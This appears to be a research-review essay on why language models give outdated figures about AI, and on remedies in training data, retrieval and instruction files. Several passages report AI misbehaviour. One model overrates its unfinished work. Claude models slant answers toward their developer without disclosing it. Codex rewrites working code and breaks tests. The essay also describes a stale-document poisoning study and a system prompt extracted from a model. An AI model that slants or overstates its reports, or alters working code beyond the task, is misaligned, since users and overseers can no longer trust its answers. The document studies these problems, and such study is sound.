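Stopping too early could explain both errors. A model that forecasts the time for a thorough job but stops too soon will finish earlier and fail more often than it predicted. Sol's behaviour on ProgramBench fits this, because it tended to stop after about half an hour whatever the task and then overrated the result. But stopping early can't be the whole explanation, because in a small test by Garikaparthi, GPT-5 completed all six multi-step tasks and still overestimated their durations by 6 to 26 times.

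A model's view of AI in general may have little influence on its view of the task in front of it, which would help explain how a model trained on old, pessimistic text about AI can still be overconfident. A model may have read that agents fail at most freelance projects and still give itself a 75% chance of fixing a particular bug, because it can think of a plausible fix. In a case described by Kaddour and colleagues, one agent gave a task a 45% chance of success before any code existed and correctly identified the main risk. Another agent, which had read a plausible solution, gave 82%, and the solution failed. Khaitan and colleagues similarly found that Sol Ultra often mistook a promising first step for a complete proof.

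Average overconfidence doesn't show whether old text lowers a model's confidence while something else, such as post-training that rewards confident answers, raises it more. An overconfidence of 30 points could come from one influence that adds 30 points, or from one that adds 40 and another that subtracts 10. The improving trend among Claude models fits the idea that old text lowers confidence, since a model whose abilities have outgrown its training text should be less overconfident. But the trend also fits models that keep giving about the same estimate while their success rate rises.

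The choice of tasks makes it hard to see whether old text lowers models' estimates of their own success. Researchers usually pick benchmarks that current models often fail, because easy ones no longer separate good models from bad. But old text should lower estimates most on tasks that earlier systems failed and current ones nearly always solve. A test could compare problems that language models have a reputation for failing, such as multiplying large numbers, with problems that the model solves just as reliably but that have no such reputation. The model would solve almost every problem in both sets, so it could hardly be overconfident. If it gave itself lower chances on the problems with the bad reputation, old text would be the likely reason.

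## Dating training documents and giving recent ones more weight

A developer can change training data in two ways to make a model's figures about AI more current. Document dating adds a date to each document, so that the model can learn which figure belongs to which time. Recency weighting means repeating newer documents or training on them last, so that the model is more likely to give the newer figure.

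The earlier example of 1,000 documents about chatbot energy use shows how the two differ. In it, 800 documents give a figure of 3 watt-hours (Wh) per query, and 200 give 0.3 Wh. Suppose the 800 are from 2023 and 2024, and the 200 are from 2025. The table gives the probability that an ideally trained model answers 0.3 Wh. It assumes that the text contains no other clues to its age, and that a random share of the documents is left undated so that the model also learns to answer undated questions.

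| Training data | Question without a date | Question about 2024 | Question about 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dated | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| New documents count 16 times | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Dated, and new documents count 16 times | 80% | 0% | 100% |

A model trained on dated documents, without extra weight on recent ones, learns when each figure applied but still usually gives the old one when a question doesn't include a date. Giving recent documents more weight without dating them makes the model usually give the new figure, even when asked about 2024.

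### Putting the year before the text

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, tested a very simple way to date training text. They took T5, a Google model that fills gaps in text, and trained it further on sentences from a million news articles for each year from 2010 to 2018. In one version, every sentence began with a prefix such as "year: 2014". A second version used the same sentences without the prefix, and a third consisted of nine separate models, one for each year.

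The models had to fill in the missing word in statements about facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer plays for. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well the words in the models' answers match the correct ones.

| Version | 2010–2018 | 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No year | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| A separate model for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year prefix | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The prefix helped by only 1.5 to 2.4 points. It made no difference in the smallest model, with 110 million weights, and added about 2 points in the largest, with 11 billion.

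When asked which position Theresa May held in 2014, the version without the year prefix answered prime minister, a job she took later that got more news coverage. The version with the prefix correctly answered home secretary. The separate yearly models did better than the undated one on answers that held for less than five years, and worse on longer-lasting ones. Figures about AI are usually short-lived, so dating may help with them more than the averages suggest.

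*TiMoE* (2025) extends the idea of separate models by combining small models trained on different periods. For a question about a given year, it switches off every model trained on later data. This reduced the number of answers that were wrong for the period by roughly 15%, but slightly lowered scores on eight standard tests.

In all of these tests, the question came with a year. A chatbot could get the year from its system prompt, but the model would have to connect it with the facts. Most of the models in the Vietnamese test failed to make that connection when they couldn't reason first. Training on dated documents might teach models to make it, but none of these studies tested a date placed in a system prompt.

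### How much a date tells the model

Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, derive what a model can gain from dates. Let i stand for a particular fact, such as someone's employer, y for the year and v for the value, such as the employer's name. If Q gives the shares in the training data, the predictions with the lowest loss are

without the year: r(v | i) = Q(v | i)

with the year: p(v | i, y) = Q(v | i, y)

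Without dates, the best prediction mixes the fact's values from all years in proportion to how often each appears. With dates, it is the value for the year in question, or a mixture if the documents from that year disagree. The year lowers the smallest possible loss by

H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y)

where H is the entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that remains. In the energy example, the first term is 0.50, the loss calculated earlier for a model that gives the old figure 80% of the time. The second is zero, because the year settles which figure is correct.

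To test this, Zhao and Zhu invented biographies for at least 25,000 people. Each person appears in 1,000 records dated between 2000 and 2024 and typically changes employer ten times. They trained models with 110 to 682 million weights on these records, either shuffled or with each person's records in date order. Depending on the run, all, half or none of the records included the year.

A model trained on dated records in shuffled order learned to answer questions about 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020. When the same dated records were presented in chronological order, the model did well only on the period it had just been trained on and soon forgot the earlier ones.

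The difference follows from the formula because, in date order, 99% of a person's consecutive records give the same values, so the model can predict the next one without using the year. The year provided at most 0.01 bits of information per record in a stretch of ordered data, compared with 0.69 bits in shuffled data. Dating and recency weighting can therefore conflict, because a model that always trains on the newest text last gains little from learning what the dates mean.

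Zhao and Zhu combined the two by shuffling the records up to 2020 and keeping those from 2021 to 2024 in order. This was the only arrangement they tried that did well on both dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present. Including dates in shuffled data was therefore not enough to do well on undated questions, as the table above suggests.

Training in date order also made models easier to update. They needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to learn a changed fact or a fact about a new person. Models trained with the combined arrangement needed 16% to 44% fewer steps than those trained with full shuffling, and each update damaged fewer of the older facts.

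The approach also worked on a larger existing model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. After further training in the combined arrangement, the model answered 98% of undated questions about current facts correctly, up from 42%. The original model had none of this extra training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the order of the records and how much from training on them at all.

In another test, Zhao and Zhu replaced years with version numbers and biographies with descriptions of invented software tools. Models trained in the combined arrangement answered 98% to 99% of questions about the latest version correctly. Of the tests, this one used the material most similar to figures about AI, which also describe named versions of a product.

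### Wrong dates and repeated figures

Real documents are harder to date than invented biographies. Thompson found that few web pages carry a reliable "last modified" date. A developer could use the date of collection instead, as *TiMoE* does, but crawlers often collect old pages again. In the recent crawls used in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026), only 30% to 40% of the addresses had never appeared before. If a crawler collected an unchanged 2023 article again in 2025, the model would learn the article's figure of 3 Wh as the figure for 2025.

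*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly a misleading date can affect a model, although it concerns dates in the model's input, not in its training data. The researchers gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each marked with the date it was written and the date it was supposedly collected. They then asked about a day for which the newer version was the right one to use.

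The researchers then swapped the two collection dates, which were only a day apart, and changed nothing else. When the older version had the collection date that matched the question, the share of correct answers fell by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open models. Most of the effect remained when the researchers told the models not to choose by collection date. The effect was much smaller when neither date was close to the one in the question, and it was small for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on the Wikipedia pages.

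A figure may be older than the document that cites it, so even a correct publication date can be wrong for the figure. Dhingra and colleagues point out that news articles also describe past and future events. Only about 4% of the sentences in their collection name a year between 2010 and 2018, so for the rest, the article's date is an approximation of the time described.

The approximation is poor for AI's energy use, because journalists kept repeating the 3 Wh figure after better ones appeared. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 documents are from 2023 and 2024 and all say 3 Wh, while the 400 from 2025 are evenly split between the two figures. There are still 800 documents with the old figure and 200 with the new one, all correctly dated. But the best prediction for 2025 is now 50% for each figure. Using the dates lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.28, which removes less than half of the uncertainty.

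Dating the claim would help more than dating the document. If a sentence written in 2025 stated that ChatGPT used at most 2.9 Wh per query in early 2023, a model could learn the figure without mistaking it for a current one. A developer could use a language model to trace such figures to their sources and add the dates, though many articles don't name a source.

### How much weight is enough

If each of the 200 newer documents counts w times, the new figure's share of the training data is

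200w ÷ (800 + 200w)

As before, the new figure leads only when w is greater than 4. Each newer document has to count 16 times for the new figure to reach 80%, and 36 times for it to reach 90%.

Repeated figures set a limit here too. If half of the 400 documents from 2025 give the old figure, weighting by date multiplies those as well, and the new figure's share becomes

200w ÷ (600 + 400w)

This approaches 50% as w grows but never reaches it. Dating documents and giving recent ones more weight can each bring a model closer to what recent documents say, but neither can make it more accurate than those documents.

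Training on the newest text last also gives it more weight, since later training can overwrite what the model learned before. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues tested this on models with 6 billion parameters in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (2026). They trained one model on web crawls from 2018 to 2025 in date order and another on shuffled crawls from 2020 to 2024, using 2.5 trillion tokens for each.

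The researchers asked both models about facts that change, such as who a team's head coach is. Each question named the year and had up to four answers to choose from. The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020 and little better than guessing on those about 2024, although its data included crawls from that year. The ordered model was right 38.6% of the time for 2024 and 34.1% for 2018. The two models did about equally well on general language tests.

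The comparison is imperfect because the ordered model's data covered more years. But its earlier versions, saved at the end of each year's data, also each did best on a year close to the end of their own data. The researchers suspect that the shuffled model favours older facts because successive crawls repeat them.

Shuffling didn't have this effect on Zhao and Zhu's biographies, and models learned every period well from them. The biographies were dated, but they also contained no surplus of old copies, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

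### Replaying old text

A model that trains only on new text tends to lose older knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some old text into the new. But old text contains outdated figures, so replay can undo part of what recency weighting achieves.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in more than 150 experiments. They took 114 web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024, trained a model on the oldest one, and then updated it with one crawl at a time. They compared updates that used only the new crawl with updates that also replayed old ones. For comparison, they also trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs about two years apart, each on all the crawls up to its cutoff.

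The table gives the results for models with 3 billion weights. Each number is the model's log perplexity minus the log perplexity of a single model trained on all the crawls, so lower is better.

| Method | Tokens used | Earlier months | Month of the latest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Half new, half replayed, with a falling learning rate | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 |
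| Retraining every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Replay almost eliminated the forgetting but made the model slightly worse on the newest text. The updated model roughly matched the retrained models on earlier months and beat them on current months, using 2.6 times less computing.

Whether replay helped depended on how fast the subject changed. Replaying all past months equally raised perplexity by about 13% on the documentation of PyTorch, a software library that didn't exist at the time of the earliest crawls, but lowered it by about 5% on questions and answers about mathematics. By the final update, equal replay left the newest month with less than 1% of the training text. Figures about AI change more like software than like mathematics, so heavy replay would probably make a model's knowledge of them worse.

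Fabre and colleagues found the same trade-off. When they replaced half of the text from 2025 with text from 2020 in the last stage of training, the model's knowledge of older facts improved slightly, but its knowledge of 2021 to 2025 got worse. Averaging the weights of the yearly models didn't help either.

Öncel and colleagues found much less of a conflict. They trained six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on educational web pages that a crawler had collected after each model's cutoff. They then tested them with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores for events after the cutoff rose by 0.043 on average, and scores for earlier events rose by 0.027. Five of the six models improved in each case. Average scores on 13 general tests changed by less than 0.01.

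The researchers attribute the lack of forgetting to pages that crawlers had visited before, which act as unplanned replay. These old pages help preserve a model's general knowledge, but they also expose it to the outdated 3 Wh figure again.

Individual answers also changed more than the averages show. On true-or-false questions about events before its cutoff, OLMo 2 7B changed 26.0% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Across all the settings that Öncel and colleagues tried, models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Some of these changes probably came from guessing, since a true-or-false question is easy to get right by luck.

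A developer with a limited budget could train on less text, since a selection of 6 billion high-quality tokens worked almost as well as 40 billion tokens of more mixed quality. The gains also survived the first step of post-training in both models that the researchers post-trained. A later step, based on preferences between answers, improved OLMo 2's scores but slightly reduced Llama 3.1's.

Adding new text before post-training may work better than compensating for old text afterwards. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues found that models do worse when their pretraining data and the test come from different times, and that fine-tuning doesn't overcome this. As an earlier section described, fine-tuning did move Llama 2 towards the answers for 2022, but the model's pretraining data already contained text from that year.

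### Choosing what to replay

Replay usually picks old documents at random. *When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts a method people use to learn with flashcards. When a document is due for review, the program uses the model's perplexity on it to judge how well the model remembers it. If the model does badly, the document returns at the next training step. The gaps between reviews grow as long as the model keeps doing well, typically from 1 step to 6, then 15, then 38.

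The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on changes to Wikipedia articles and tested it on 500 questions about the old versions and 500 about the new. With either kind of replay, a fifth of the training text was old.

| Training | Old versions | New versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | about 40% |
| New text only | 43.0% | 42.4% |
| Random replay | 46.2% | 39.8% |
| Scheduled replay | 51.6% | about 42% |

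Scheduled replay scored highest on the old versions without scoring lower on the new ones. But each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so its advantage over random replay on the new versions could be due to chance.

The larger effects are harder to trust. TinyLlama, a smaller model, fell from 54.3% to 11.7% on old versions after training on new text only, while scheduled replay kept it at 49.0%. But the questions follow the format of a well-known four-option test, where guessing scores about 25%. A model that scores 11.7% has probably lost the ability to answer in the expected form, so its score may not show how much old information it retains. Oddly, TinyLlama's score on old versions also fell by half when the share of replayed old text rose from 20% to 35%.

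Llama's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 77.6% to 38.8% after training on new text only and to 6.8% with random replay, but fell only to 76.7% with the schedule. Each result comes from one training run, so concluding that random replay is worse than no replay would require repeating the experiment.

The schedule has a more basic problem with outdated figures. Once a model has learned that a query uses 0.3 Wh, it will be worse at predicting an undated document that gives the figure as 3 Wh. The program would treat this as forgetting and bring the old document back sooner, which would push the model back towards the old figure. If the document carried its date, the model could remember both figures and still predict the old one there.

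### What changes for figures about AI

None of these studies tested figures about AI, and the facts they used are easier to date. In Zhao and Zhu's data, every record is correct for its year, but a figure about AI often depends on more than the year. An ordinary chatbot query and a prompt to a coding agent can differ several hundredfold in energy use during the same month, so the label i in the formula has to include the system and the workload. Otherwise, the model learns a mixture of figures for different systems and workloads, even if every document is dated correctly.

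Labeling documents by year may also be too coarse. Google's figure for the median Gemini prompt fell so quickly that a single label for 2024 or 2025 would cover very different values. Dhingra and colleagues left labeling by month or day to later work.

Giving recent documents more weight helps only if some of them contain the figure in question, and many AI figures appear in few documents. The ordered model that Fabre and colleagues trained scored about 0.4 out of 1 when it had to write out answers about the most popular tenth of subjects, and only 0.10 to 0.15 for the less popular half. A famous estimate of ChatGPT's energy use is probably an easy case, but the price of a model released a few weeks before the cutoff is not.

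Models that have already trained heavily may also absorb less from new text. In the tests by Öncel and colleagues, OLMo 2 7B gained 0.09 on events after its cutoff. The Llama models, most of which had trained on far more text, gained less, and one lost a little. The researchers warn that the models also differ in other ways. If the pattern holds for leading commercial models, developers would need more new text, or larger changes to the weights, to replace an old figure.

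A useful experiment would train four copies of an open model on the same articles about AI. One copy would get dated articles, one would get extra weight on the newest articles, one would get both, and one would get neither. Each copy would answer questions about prices, test scores and energy use, some of which specify a date. Li and colleagues call dating training documents a promising next step for their web-scale tests, so the two remedies could be compared on much more realistic data than biographies.

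### Writing documents to correct a figure

A developer can also write new documents that state the correct figure. In the energy example, the developer would have to add more than 600 documents for the new figure to outnumber the old one. Because the developer chooses what these documents say, they can work even if half of all recent articles are wrong, when recency weighting can't.

Earlier sections give reasons to think this would work. Documents that named Llama Nemotron changed that model's behaviour, and the examples of well-behaved AI in *Alignment Pretraining* had most of their effect even when researchers added them only at the end of training. Those documents described how AI systems behave, and it is unclear whether the method would work as well for prices and success rates, but figures are at least easy to state and check.

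Training documents should state the model, task and date that each figure applies to. For example, a document could give Claude Fable 5.2's price as of November 2026 and add that later models may cost more or less. Several hundred documents without this context could make the model being trained very confident about a price and harder to correct after the next price change.

Post-training examples are a cheaper way to teach the same facts. Shifting the dates in OLMo 2's examples changed the year it stated, but its verb tenses often still implied an earlier year. Similarly, a model might learn to give its correct price when asked but still rely on an older one when planning how to spend a budget, so a developer would have to test both its answers and its plans.

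### After release

No training data can cover what happens after a developer stops collecting it. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that the topics and style of large web collections drift steadily over the years. A model's performance also suffers more when it is trained on older text and tested on newer text than the reverse. The year prefix doesn't supply the missing information, since none of the models Dhingra and colleagues trained could give the answers that changed after 2018. Their model with year prefixes did better on 2019 and 2020 mainly because it kept the answers that were still correct.

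Frequent updates shorten the delay but don't remove it. If a figure falls steadily, as fast as Google's figure for Gemini did, a value that was correct four months ago is now about 3.2 times the current value, and one from a month ago is 1.3 times the current value. Because of the gap between Claude Fable 5.2's cutoff and its release, it would have had such errors on its first day even with perfect training.

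Dating training documents may still help a model recognise which of its facts are out of date. Dhingra and colleagues asked their models about years up to 2029 and measured how confident they remained in the answers from 2018. The model with the year prefix lost confidence faster in answers that had changed before than in those that had stayed the same. On a separate set of 86 questions, it also became more uncertain about the location of events that move to a new city every year than about the location of a landmark. A model trained on figures for AI's energy use that were labelled by year and fell each year could learn to be less confident in the latest figure in its training data.

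## Giving a model current facts when it answers

Retrieval can give a model figures that its training data could not contain, including its own price and test scores. To use them correctly, the model must treat the figure from its training as one that may be outdated, search, find a current source, use that source instead of the trained figure, and match the new figure to the right system and workload. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only 59% of the time.

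### A question about energy use

Global Footprint Network's *Digging Deeper* (2026) contains an exchange in which most of these steps went well. The environmental organisation had asked several language models how much electricity its AI-assisted studies used, and doubled the answers to allow for training. Chatbots estimated that an ordinary prompt uses 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours (Wh), while de Vries's 2023 commentary implied about ten times as much. The organisation asked a chatbot with web search to reconcile the two estimates.

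The chatbot found the paper by Oviedo and colleagues, which calls the 2023 estimate outdated. The chatbot attributed most of the gap to that estimate's assumptions, including about 4,000 tokens of input per exchange. It recommended 0.3 to 0.7 Wh for an ordinary query and gave separate ranges for reasoning models and agents.

Even so, the organisation's introduction to the exchange cites the 2023 estimate as a possible sign of "bias toward lower estimates" in the models' answers.

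This is a single, easy example. The user had already spotted the conflict, and a recent paper dealt with exactly this question. Someone who just asks how much energy a chatbot uses gives the model less help. Even here, the chatbot said its range was valid "today", although Google's measurement was already 15 months old.

### Noticing that a figure may be old

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested when commercial models decide to search. Half of their 400 questions were about news from two days in November 2025, after the models' cutoffs as far as the researchers knew. The other half were about well-known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and on 1% of the others, which is close to ideal. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it got 38 of 39 right when it did search.

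The two models that searched most also did better on news questions that contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent". They scored 0.83 to 0.85 on those questions and 0.57 to 0.58 on questions without a cue. The score is the number of questions a model searched for and got right, minus the number where it failed to act on its lack of knowledge, divided by the total.

Outdated figures about AI are probably a harder case than events after a model's cutoff. When someone asks which metal fell in price in New Delhi on a day after the cutoff, the training data contains no answer, so the need to search is obvious. It is less obvious when someone asks about ChatGPT's energy use, because the training data does contain an answer and people seldom put a date in that question.

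Instructions to search can help, but some work only when the model is uncertain. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) includes unpublished OpenAI search instructions that researchers extracted from GPT-4.1-mini. Under these instructions, the model should search for prices, news and product releases, and whenever it would otherwise refuse to answer because its knowledge might be out of date. The second rule doesn't help when the model would confidently give an old figure.

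The same problem arises within a long conversation, when an agent looks something up and then reuses it later. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, gave 18 models conversations that ended with a question the agent could answer from an earlier result or by calling a tool again. People had judged which was better, given how much time had passed. The researchers scored each model as

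score = ½ × (share of necessary calls made + share of unnecessary calls avoided)

Random guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, and with them no model scored above 65%. Timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not they needed to. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of their written reasoning samples.

A general reminder that time had passed had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Further training on such decisions greatly improved the open models tested. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may do better.

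### Finding a current source

A model that assumes the wrong year can write a bad search query, for example by adding "2024" to it. Tabbit, a third-party site, reproduces a Google template for Gemini 3 Flash that includes an instruction to use the supplied date when writing search queries, along with the line "Remember it is 2026 this year."

Search tools can also have trouble telling old pages from new ones. Many systems turn the question and each document into lists of numbers, q and d, and rank documents by cosine similarity:

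similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Ordinary retrieval ranks documents by how closely their meaning matches the question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes a deadline from 30 days to 60. Both versions are about equally similar to a question about the deadline, so the ranking doesn't show which is in force. Two articles that differ only in whether they say 3 Wh or 0.3 Wh would cause the same problem. The paper cites an earlier system that tracks document versions and answered 90% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

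After a search, a model may read only the summaries on the results page. According to *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026), this habit caused unstable results in a six-day test of eight models in January 2026. The best models averaged 46%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy changed by more than 11 points within a day. A strict instruction to prioritize the current time over dates in the search results raised accuracy on some questions, so prompts about time can sometimes help.

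### Choosing between memory and a document

Models nearly always use a current document once it is in the input. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the correct answer had changed. When given a document that supported the current answer, the models they tested followed it in 97% to 100% of trials.

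But models also rely on outdated documents. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly on its own and added one outdated document. This made 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's answers wrong. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Stronger models are affected too. In a separate stress test, a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it.

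Retrieval can therefore make a model's knowledge of AI worse. A model that has learned the 0.3 Wh figure might find a 2023 article and give the older figure of 3 Wh instead.

A date on a document gives only limited protection against outdated answers. For 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date of the question, from one when the advice was still valid to one after it had been superseded. This changed the models' answers only slightly. But if the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model did so in 47 cases when a sentence gave the limit and in all 50 when a table did.

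Figures about AI rarely come with such a limit, because no authority withdraws an energy estimate. Oviedo and colleagues came close to doing so by explicitly criticising the older figure in their paper, and that criticism may be why the chatbot answered the Global Footprint Network's question so well.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct document, as Gemini did when its reasoning treated news from 2026 as simulated. Google Cloud's guide to prompting Gemini 3 warns that the model may rely on its training data when the supplied text contradicts it, and recommends telling the model to use only the supplied text. This instruction should help when the text is current, but the results on outdated documents suggest that it would do more harm when the text is old.

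### Matching the figure to the question

A model can find the right page and still use the wrong one. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested models on 144 questions about changing facts. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%, the best overall result. To find what caused the remaining errors, they checked whether the model had retrieved the necessary evidence. They then asked it again with only that evidence, and once more with the other pages restored.

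For the two leading models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main problem came after retrieval. They often retrieved all the information they needed, but conflicting pages misled them.

In a second test, the researchers supplied fixed sets of documents, keeping their number and length similar while changing what the misleading ones contained.

| Documents in the input | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
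|---|---|---|
| Correct sources only | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| With outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| With redated old pages and invented claims as well | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated pages did much less damage here than in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues. The two studies used different measures, but here the model was also always given a current page, and it could often find the answer by choosing the newest one. For developers, ensuring that the model sees at least one current source may matter more than keeping out every old one.

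Choosing the newest page fails when that page answers a different question. The researchers give the example of a recent page about the United States when the question is about the whole world. With AI, the newest energy figure a model finds might be Hausfather's 150 Wh for a prompt to a coding agent, which is about 500 times the figure for an ordinary chat query.

The redated pages resemble recent articles that repeat the 3 Wh estimate. Models rely heavily on surface details such as dates and web addresses. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents, accuracy fell by 7.3 points, and it fell by 23.6 points when they swapped the web addresses of correct and unreliable ones.

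One remedy is to have the model judge each document's relevance and reliability before it answers. When the documents included redated and invented pages and the model could see their addresses, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen3.8's from 43.1% to 59.0%, but lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's from 34.8% to 19.8%. It made little difference when the only misleading pages were outdated ones. Ahmed and colleagues found that sorting documents by date reduced the harm from old documents by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were accurate, but could favour outdated documents when the dates were wrong.

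The chatbot in the Global Footprint Network exchange distinguished between workloads, and this mattered more to the organisation's total than the dispute over the 2023 figure. The organisation assumed that its studies used about 2 kilowatt-hours a month. That is enough for roughly 3,000 to 6,700 ordinary queries by the chatbot's estimate, but only about 49 median sessions with a coding agent by Couch's estimate, or 13 prompts by Hausfather's.

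### Checking a model's account of its own costs

The organisation suspected bias because of a figure that was probably too high, but there are better reasons to be wary. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had users mention a possible investment in an AI company and ask how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

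Bias can also affect which sources a model chooses. In another test, users weighing a job offer asked for research on how important interesting work is. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper about making a dull job more interesting in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The models rarely acknowledged the company's influence on their answers, although Fable often mentioned a possible conflict of interest when the offer was from Anthropic.

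*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models favour AI as a field. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised models' salary predictions by about 10%. Neither study covered AI's energy or water use, so a bias towards low estimates of either is possible but unproven.

A reader could test a model for bias towards its developer with the method that Betley and colleagues used. In separate conversations, the reader would ask the model how much energy the same task uses on its developer's system and on a competitor's, describing both systems as having the same size and hardware. A consistent difference would suggest bias. This test can't detect a bias in favour of the whole industry, so the reader would need an outside figure to check for that.

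Oviedo and colleagues report medians of 0.31 Wh for 300 tokens and 3.91 Wh for 5,000, or about 0.8 to 1 Wh per thousand tokens of output on a large model of 2025. A reader can estimate the energy a model used by multiplying this rate by the number of tokens it produced, including its hidden reasoning. The estimate will be rough, because companies don't publish the size of their models and long inputs add to the total.

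Response time is a poor substitute for token count when estimating an answer's energy use. The Global Footprint Network also asked the chatbot whether an answer's energy use could be worked out from the 105 seconds it took. The chatbot replied that multiplying 105 seconds by a chip's 700 watts gives 20 Wh, but that the chip serves many users at once and some of the time is spent on web searches. It suggested about 4 Wh if the answer was similar to a 5,000-token reasoning task.

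The price of a subscription doesn't help much either, because it is compatible with almost any estimate of the energy used per query. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the $20 from a monthly subscription would buy 200 kilowatt-hours, enough for about 69,000 queries even at 2.9 Wh each.

Repeating a calculation can confirm the arithmetic without showing that the result is accurate. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, investigated a claim comparing ChatGPT's emissions with those of a transatlantic flight. Its fact-checkers got the same values using the same public calculator and assumptions, but they couldn't tell how close those values were to reality without data from OpenAI. The best check on a company's own system would be a measurement by outsiders with access to the machines.

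### Outdated instructions

Outdated text can also reach a model as an instruction, and models give instructions more weight than retrieved pages. The clearest evidence comes from coding agents. Many software projects include a file that tells agents how to work on the code, and these files often aren't updated when the code changes.

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file asked for one coding convention and the existing code used another. They had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex add a feature to each, and 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex changed working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the changes broke the project's original tests.

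The researchers then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, instructing agents to follow the existing code when the documentation contradicts it and to report each conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and all tests passed.

Xu and Wu think the agents followed the file because it reached them as an instruction, while the code arrived as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output lower so that hidden commands in a web page can't take control of them. The results fit this explanation, but an agent could also reasonably assume that the team wanted to move to the convention in the file and hadn't yet updated the code. The added sentence would also settle which convention the team wanted.

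A similar sentence should help most when a system prompt contains an outdated fact. If the prompt gives an old price and the developer's website gives a new one, the instruction and the retrieved page conflict in the same way. The developer could tell the model to follow the website and mention the difference.

The result applies less well to figures a model remembers from training. In the experiment, the current convention was always in the project, and the code was always right. On the web, the model first has to find the current figure, and no simple rule identifies the best source. For example, the newest page may repeat an old estimate or describe another workload. A remembered figure also isn't an instruction, so it may not have the authority that the file had. Models already follow current documents almost every time, so adding a sentence about which source takes precedence could help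 only a little.

Correcting an outdated instruction seems to work better than deleting it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three real instructions that had become wrong, across 732 agent runs. Agents ran an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs, but never used an outdated location that their tasks didn't require. No agent repaired the instruction file. They fixed the bugs almost every time, so success rates didn't reflect the wasted work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls per run with the outdated command than with a corrected one. Deleting the command didn't reduce its tool calls, because it then had to work out how to run the tests.

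By analogy, removing an old price from a system prompt could leave the model with an even older one from its training data.

### What system prompts supply

Developers use system prompts mainly to correct a model's beliefs about its identity and the date. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that reproduces the prompts in English, shows how the company updates them. The October 30 version lists Fable 5.1 among the newest public models, and the November 9 version replaces it with Fable 5.2. Both give the current date and a reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of May 2026. The November version tells Claude to say when its knowledge could be out of date and to suggest a web search.

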